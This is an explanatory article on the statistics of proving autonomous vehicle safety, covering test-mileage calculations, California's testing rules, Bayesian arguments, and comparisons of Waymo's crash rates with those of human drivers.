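In 2021, the US federal road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Such reports help regulators find problems after a car is in use, but they are not a test it must pass beforehand.

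### California's minimum mileage

California requires a minimum test distance for autonomous vehicles. Under the current rules, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one, driving 50,000 miles in each phase for a light vehicle or 500,000 for a heavy one. The law firm Covington, in *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), gives the totals before commercial driverless use as 100,000 miles for light vehicles and 1 million for heavy ones.

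The total for a light vehicle is 100,000 miles, or 1/2,750 of the 275 million that RAND calculated for a test without a death. RAND's 100 cars would drive it in 40 hours. Only 50,000 of those miles are driven without a safety driver. A car that completes them without a death could still, at the 5 percent level, have a death rate 5,500 times the human one. Crashes are more frequent than deaths, but 50,000 miles is too few to measure them well either. At the reported human rate, about 0.1 crashes would be expected over that distance, so a car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39 percent chance of finishing without one. The mileage is enough to identify a very bad car and give the DMV some data, but not to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

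The DMV also asks for a safety case. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) states that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so manufacturers must explain which standards and methods they used. They describe the safety case and how the evidence supports it, but don't have to submit all the evidence. This gives the DMV less technical material to review but makes errors harder to find. The DMV can request more information about particular incidents.

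Once a company's cars are in use, the California DMV can restrict how many it runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. These powers resemble the limited introduction that Wachenfeld proposed and the adaptive regulation that Kalra and Paddock recommended, although the announcement cites none of them. California lets officials decide on these restrictions instead of using a formula like Wachenfeld's.

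### Customers' miles as a target

Tesla looked instead to its customers to drive the billions of miles that a test fleet could not, since their cars already had a driver assistance system. In his *Master Plan, Part Deux* of July 2016, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, expected worldwide regulatory approval to take about 6 billion miles. The fleet was then collecting just over 3 million miles a day, and at that rate would need about five and a half years. Musk's estimate was close to the 5 billion miles that RAND had published three months earlier, but he did not cite RAND or explain how he reached it. In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data.

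Developers use training data to improve the software, whereas both calculations of test distance assume that the car stays the same. When customers switch the system off in heavy rain, the record also becomes less useful for predicting how the car would drive itself in those conditions.

The larger difficulty is that accident rates from supervised driving reflect both the car and the driver, whereas Wachenfeld and RAND asked how often a car has accidents when nobody is there to correct it. Suppose a supervised fleet has half the human death rate, and its drivers catch 99 out of every 100 errors that would have killed someone. Without the drivers, the death rate would be 100 times higher, or 50 times the human rate. The accident record doesn't show what share of errors the drivers catch, so a longer record does not solve the problem.

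Werling and colleagues show why a supervised system is much easier to approve. For a lane-keeping system with a limit on how sharply it can steer, one failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable because the driver can correct it. A carmaker can demonstrate that rate with ordinary field tests.

Driver interventions are an imperfect substitute for crashes as a measure of safety, because drivers often take over as a precaution and nobody knows what the car would have done next. California used to make companies report every such takeover, called a disengagement, during tests. The state's DMV has now dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and asks only about takeovers that follow a system failure affecting the driving.

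Engineers can still use customers' driving to find out how often particular situations occur. In one example from Werling and colleagues, engineers learned from fleet data that cars were cutting in because the next lane was congested, so they limited how much faster the automated car may drive than the traffic beside it. Wachenfeld also proposed running the automation virtually in cars that people drive, so that engineers can compare its decisions with the driver's. They could then test the software in real traffic before anyone depended on it, although they would still have to simulate what would have happened had it been in control.

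## Critics of the calculation and the record of driverless fleets

Most critics of the two calculations accept the arithmetic but dispute the inputs. They argue that developers know more about a car than its mileage, that crashes that kill nobody are also evidence, and that a car whose software keeps changing has no single accident rate. The first critics had almost no record of driverless cars to check these arguments against. That record is now long, and most of the usable part comes from Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project and runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

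### Evidence from before the test

Neither calculation includes what developers learned while designing the car, checking its software or simulating it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) include this knowledge through Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a probability that the car is safe and revises it as test results come in. A test without deaths contains so little information that the starting assumptions can decide the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a method they call conservative Bayesian inference. They ask the assessor mainly for one number, the confidence before the test that the car has reached a stated safety goal, and then choose the set of starting assumptions that fits this number and is least favourable to the car.

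Let *h* be the human death rate per mile, *g* the goal, and *θ* (theta) the prior confidence that the car has reached the goal. For a test without deaths, the least favourable assumption is that the car only just meets the goal, with probability *θ*, or is otherwise only just worse than human drivers. A car at the goal completes *n* miles without a death with probability e^(−*gn*), and a car at the human rate does so with probability e^(−*hn*). After such a test,

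odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers = *θ* ÷ (1 − *θ*) × e^((*h* − *g*)*n*).

In the paper's example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and the assessor wants to be 95 percent sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, which means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90 percent confident before the test starts with odds of 9 to 1. The test has to slightly more than double those odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. One who is 50 percent confident needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's result, but the two 95 percent figures have different meanings. RAND's describes how rarely an unsafe car would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular car is safe.

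The saving comes entirely from the starting confidence, and at 95 percent the formula gives a distance of zero. An assessor who starts at 90 percent already believes that the car is very probably a hundred times safer than human drivers, a much stronger claim than the test is meant to support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence for this starting confidence could come from simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can check these by conventional methods because they do not depend on machine learning. But Zhao and colleagues say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels now wanted is an unsolved problem.

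A single death also removes the advantage. The same assessor, with 90 percent prior confidence, would then need about 1.6 billion miles to support the claim, compared with 435 million by the ordinary method. The example allows for a nearly perfect car, with as little as one death in 10^15 miles, and a death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. It is odd that allowing for a nearly perfect car makes the result worse, but this follows from requiring so little information from the assessor.

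Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author, returned to the subject in December 2025 in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He still considers this reasoning more realistic than RAND's, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it drives. The group's later work allows for changes in the car or in its use. Even so, he wrote, "strong claims remain hard to prove", and confidence after a safe test depends heavily on confidence before it. In 1993 he and Bev Littlewood had similarly argued that the flying done before an airliner's certification added almost nothing to the case engineers could already make for a rate of at most one accident in a billion hours.

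### Crashes that kill nobody

Other critics argue that there is no need to wait for deaths to judge a car's safety. They say a car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, and that ordinary crashes are common enough to count within a few million miles.

Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, argued in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles to test a robocar* (2017) that a developer needs to show only that the car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers. Society treats teenagers this way, licensing them after a basic test even though they crash more than experienced drivers, and withdrawing the licence if their record is very bad. Templeton would start with simulation and supervised driving, then let customers use the cars while the developer tracks every incident, much as in Wachenfeld's monitored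 introduction.

His standard is far easier to meet. By RAND's formula, 27.5 million miles without a death are enough to rule out a death rate ten times that of human drivers, but not one only five times as high as theirs, so the public would have to accept considerable uncertainty.

A small study shows how quickly less severe crashes can give a result. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The human drivers had 66 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury in 5.6 million miles, or one per 85,027 miles. Jäger and colleagues assumed that the drivers caused half of these, which gives one at-fault crash per 170,054 miles. By February 2024 Waymo's cars had driven 1.24 million miles without a test driver and had 21 crashes. The researchers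 read the crash reports, judged the Waymo car to be at fault in five, and classed two of those as risking injury. At the human rate, about 7.3 such crashes would be expected over the same distance, and the chance of two or fewer would be 2.4 percent. The study therefore gives 97.6 percent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as the ride-hail drivers.

This conclusion depends on very few judgements. If one more crash had counted as risking injury, the confidence would have been 93 percent. Fault was judged crash by crash for Waymo but assumed to be evenly split for the human drivers. Regardless of fault, Waymo had one crash of any kind per 59,000 miles and the human drivers one per 15,400, so the advantage does not come only from the judgements about fault. Deaths could not be compared because the study had no count of fatal crashes among the human drivers.

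### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes that set off an airbag was 91 percent below the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval, 76 to 98 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and no crash type was significantly more frequent.

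Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of these, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. The table compares the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance with the number Waymo's cars had, whoever was at fault. The intervals come from applying the Poisson distribution to Waymo's counts and treating the human benchmark as exact. Some crashes appear in more than one row.

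| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
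| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for differences this large. The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo takes its benchmark from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds the estimated 32 percent that people do not report. Without this addition, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

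Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, while Kalra and Paddock counted crashes. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but a crash often involves several vehicles, so there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company records a crash every time one of its cars is in one, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous when measured against RAND's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles.

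Philip Koopman, an American specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that companies have an incentive to pick a favourable baseline. They might count only crashes that were mostly their car's fault, or only insurance claims that were paid, or compare easy driving with an average that includes dangerous conditions. Waymo's main comparison avoids the first two choices, but the third is harder to rule out. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later Waymo study, found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and the published benchmark does not adjust for time of day. This omission could favour Waymo or human drivers, depending on when the taxis are busiest.

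The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re answered the objection about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's taxis had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars. Waymo can't make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

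In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that driverless car companies sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 22 percent qualified, including 64 involving driverless Waymos. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 68 percent below the human rate. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own figures. The results varied by city, from 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

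Even this check depends on Waymo voluntarily publishing its driverless mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that reports crashes. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but the method cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

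### Whether the record covers deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that RAND required without a death, and the record contains a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. RAND's method counts deaths regardless of fault. The required distance rises to 435 million miles with one death and 711 million with three.

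Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Its category for serious injury or death contains three crashes, excluding any for which it could not get the police report. At RAND's national rate, about three deaths would be expected over the same distance. Even if Waymo's crashes caused only one death, a fleet no safer than average would have a 21 percent chance of having one or none. The comparison is also rough because RAND's rate includes rural roads and freeways.

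The argument that driverless cars reduce deaths therefore has to be indirect. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so each of those crashes would have to be 5.6 times as likely to kill somebody for the death rates to be equal. But a smaller share of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, 1.6 percent compared with 5.7 percent in the human benchmark. An IIHS researcher quoted in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) said that the cars "have never run off the road into trees", as people sometimes do.

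This is good evidence about how human drivers usually cause deaths on city streets, but software might fail in other ways. Human drivers have many minor crashes for each fatal one, and the ratio may differ for software that occasionally misreads a scene at full speed. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag where 13 were expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation tests the software on human mistakes, so it cannot show how often the software would make new ones.

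In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, software researcher Derek Jones called RAND's prediction that testing would take hundreds of years "just silly", because a larger fleet would need far less time. But the prediction was for a test fleet before mass use. Waymo's history does not contradict it, because most of the evidence about the company's safety came from driving after it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

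### Software updates and average risk

Koopman called the RAND paper dated. He argued that earlier experience may be invalidated by any change in the surroundings or any software update, and updates may come as often as weekly. Waymo's figures combine all its software releases. The company defends this by saying that safety researchers commonly combine versions and that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics.

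This matters more for deaths than for injury crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, which implies that the fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. Over 4 million miles, there would be about 15 injury crashes at the human rate and about 3 at Waymo's usual rate. A software release that had injury crashes as often as the average human driver would probably stand out within a week or two. For deaths, the same fleet would need more than a year on unchanged software to drive RAND's 275 million miles.

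A bad software release would barely change the long-run average. If one release had ten times the usual rate of injury crashes for a week, it would cause about 24 additional crashes, and Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 80 percent. To detect such a fault, a regulator would have to monitor the most recent miles, as Wachenfeld proposed.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the effect of updates from the trend in disengagements, in which test drivers take over from the car. They fitted several statistical models to 528 disengagements over 51 months of Waymo's testing, and the better models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. But the latest update might have broken the trend, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure. The researchers therefore recommend the models for planning tests but reject them for deciding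 whether a car is safe. Waymo likewise uses its safety case to approve each release, and later checks the crash record to see whether that process works.

New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and none of its five cities gets much snow. Crashes may also come in clusters, because every car runs the same software and one fault can affect the whole fleet. If injury crashes came in groups of five, the uncertainty would be 2.2 times as large, and the reduction would lie between about 76 and 88 percent. That would still be a clear reduction in injury crashes, but a result based on three serious crashes would be much less secure.

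Strigini agrees with Koopman that real cars change, but he defends the simple model as a best case. On this view, developers need at least 275 million miles if their only evidence is driving without a death. The exception is a car known to improve with each update, because its older miles make it look less safe than it is now. Developers would need other evidence to know that it had improved.

Koopman's remaining objection, which would apply even if the car never changed, is that a lower average can hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. The figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are reassuring about these broad groups, but the totals can hide harm to smaller ones. Suppose wheelchair users were involved in 1 percent, or about ten, of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo's cars injured them twice as often, there would be about 20 such crashes,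 and the overall reduction could still be 80 percent. For a group that suffers 1 percent of road deaths, RAND's test would require 27.5 billion miles without a death in that group.

Koopman also objects to negligent driving and to behaviour that destroys public trust, whatever the fleet's average crash rate. A car that runs a red light without crashing doesn't add to the crash count, so regulators have to look for that kind of driving directly.
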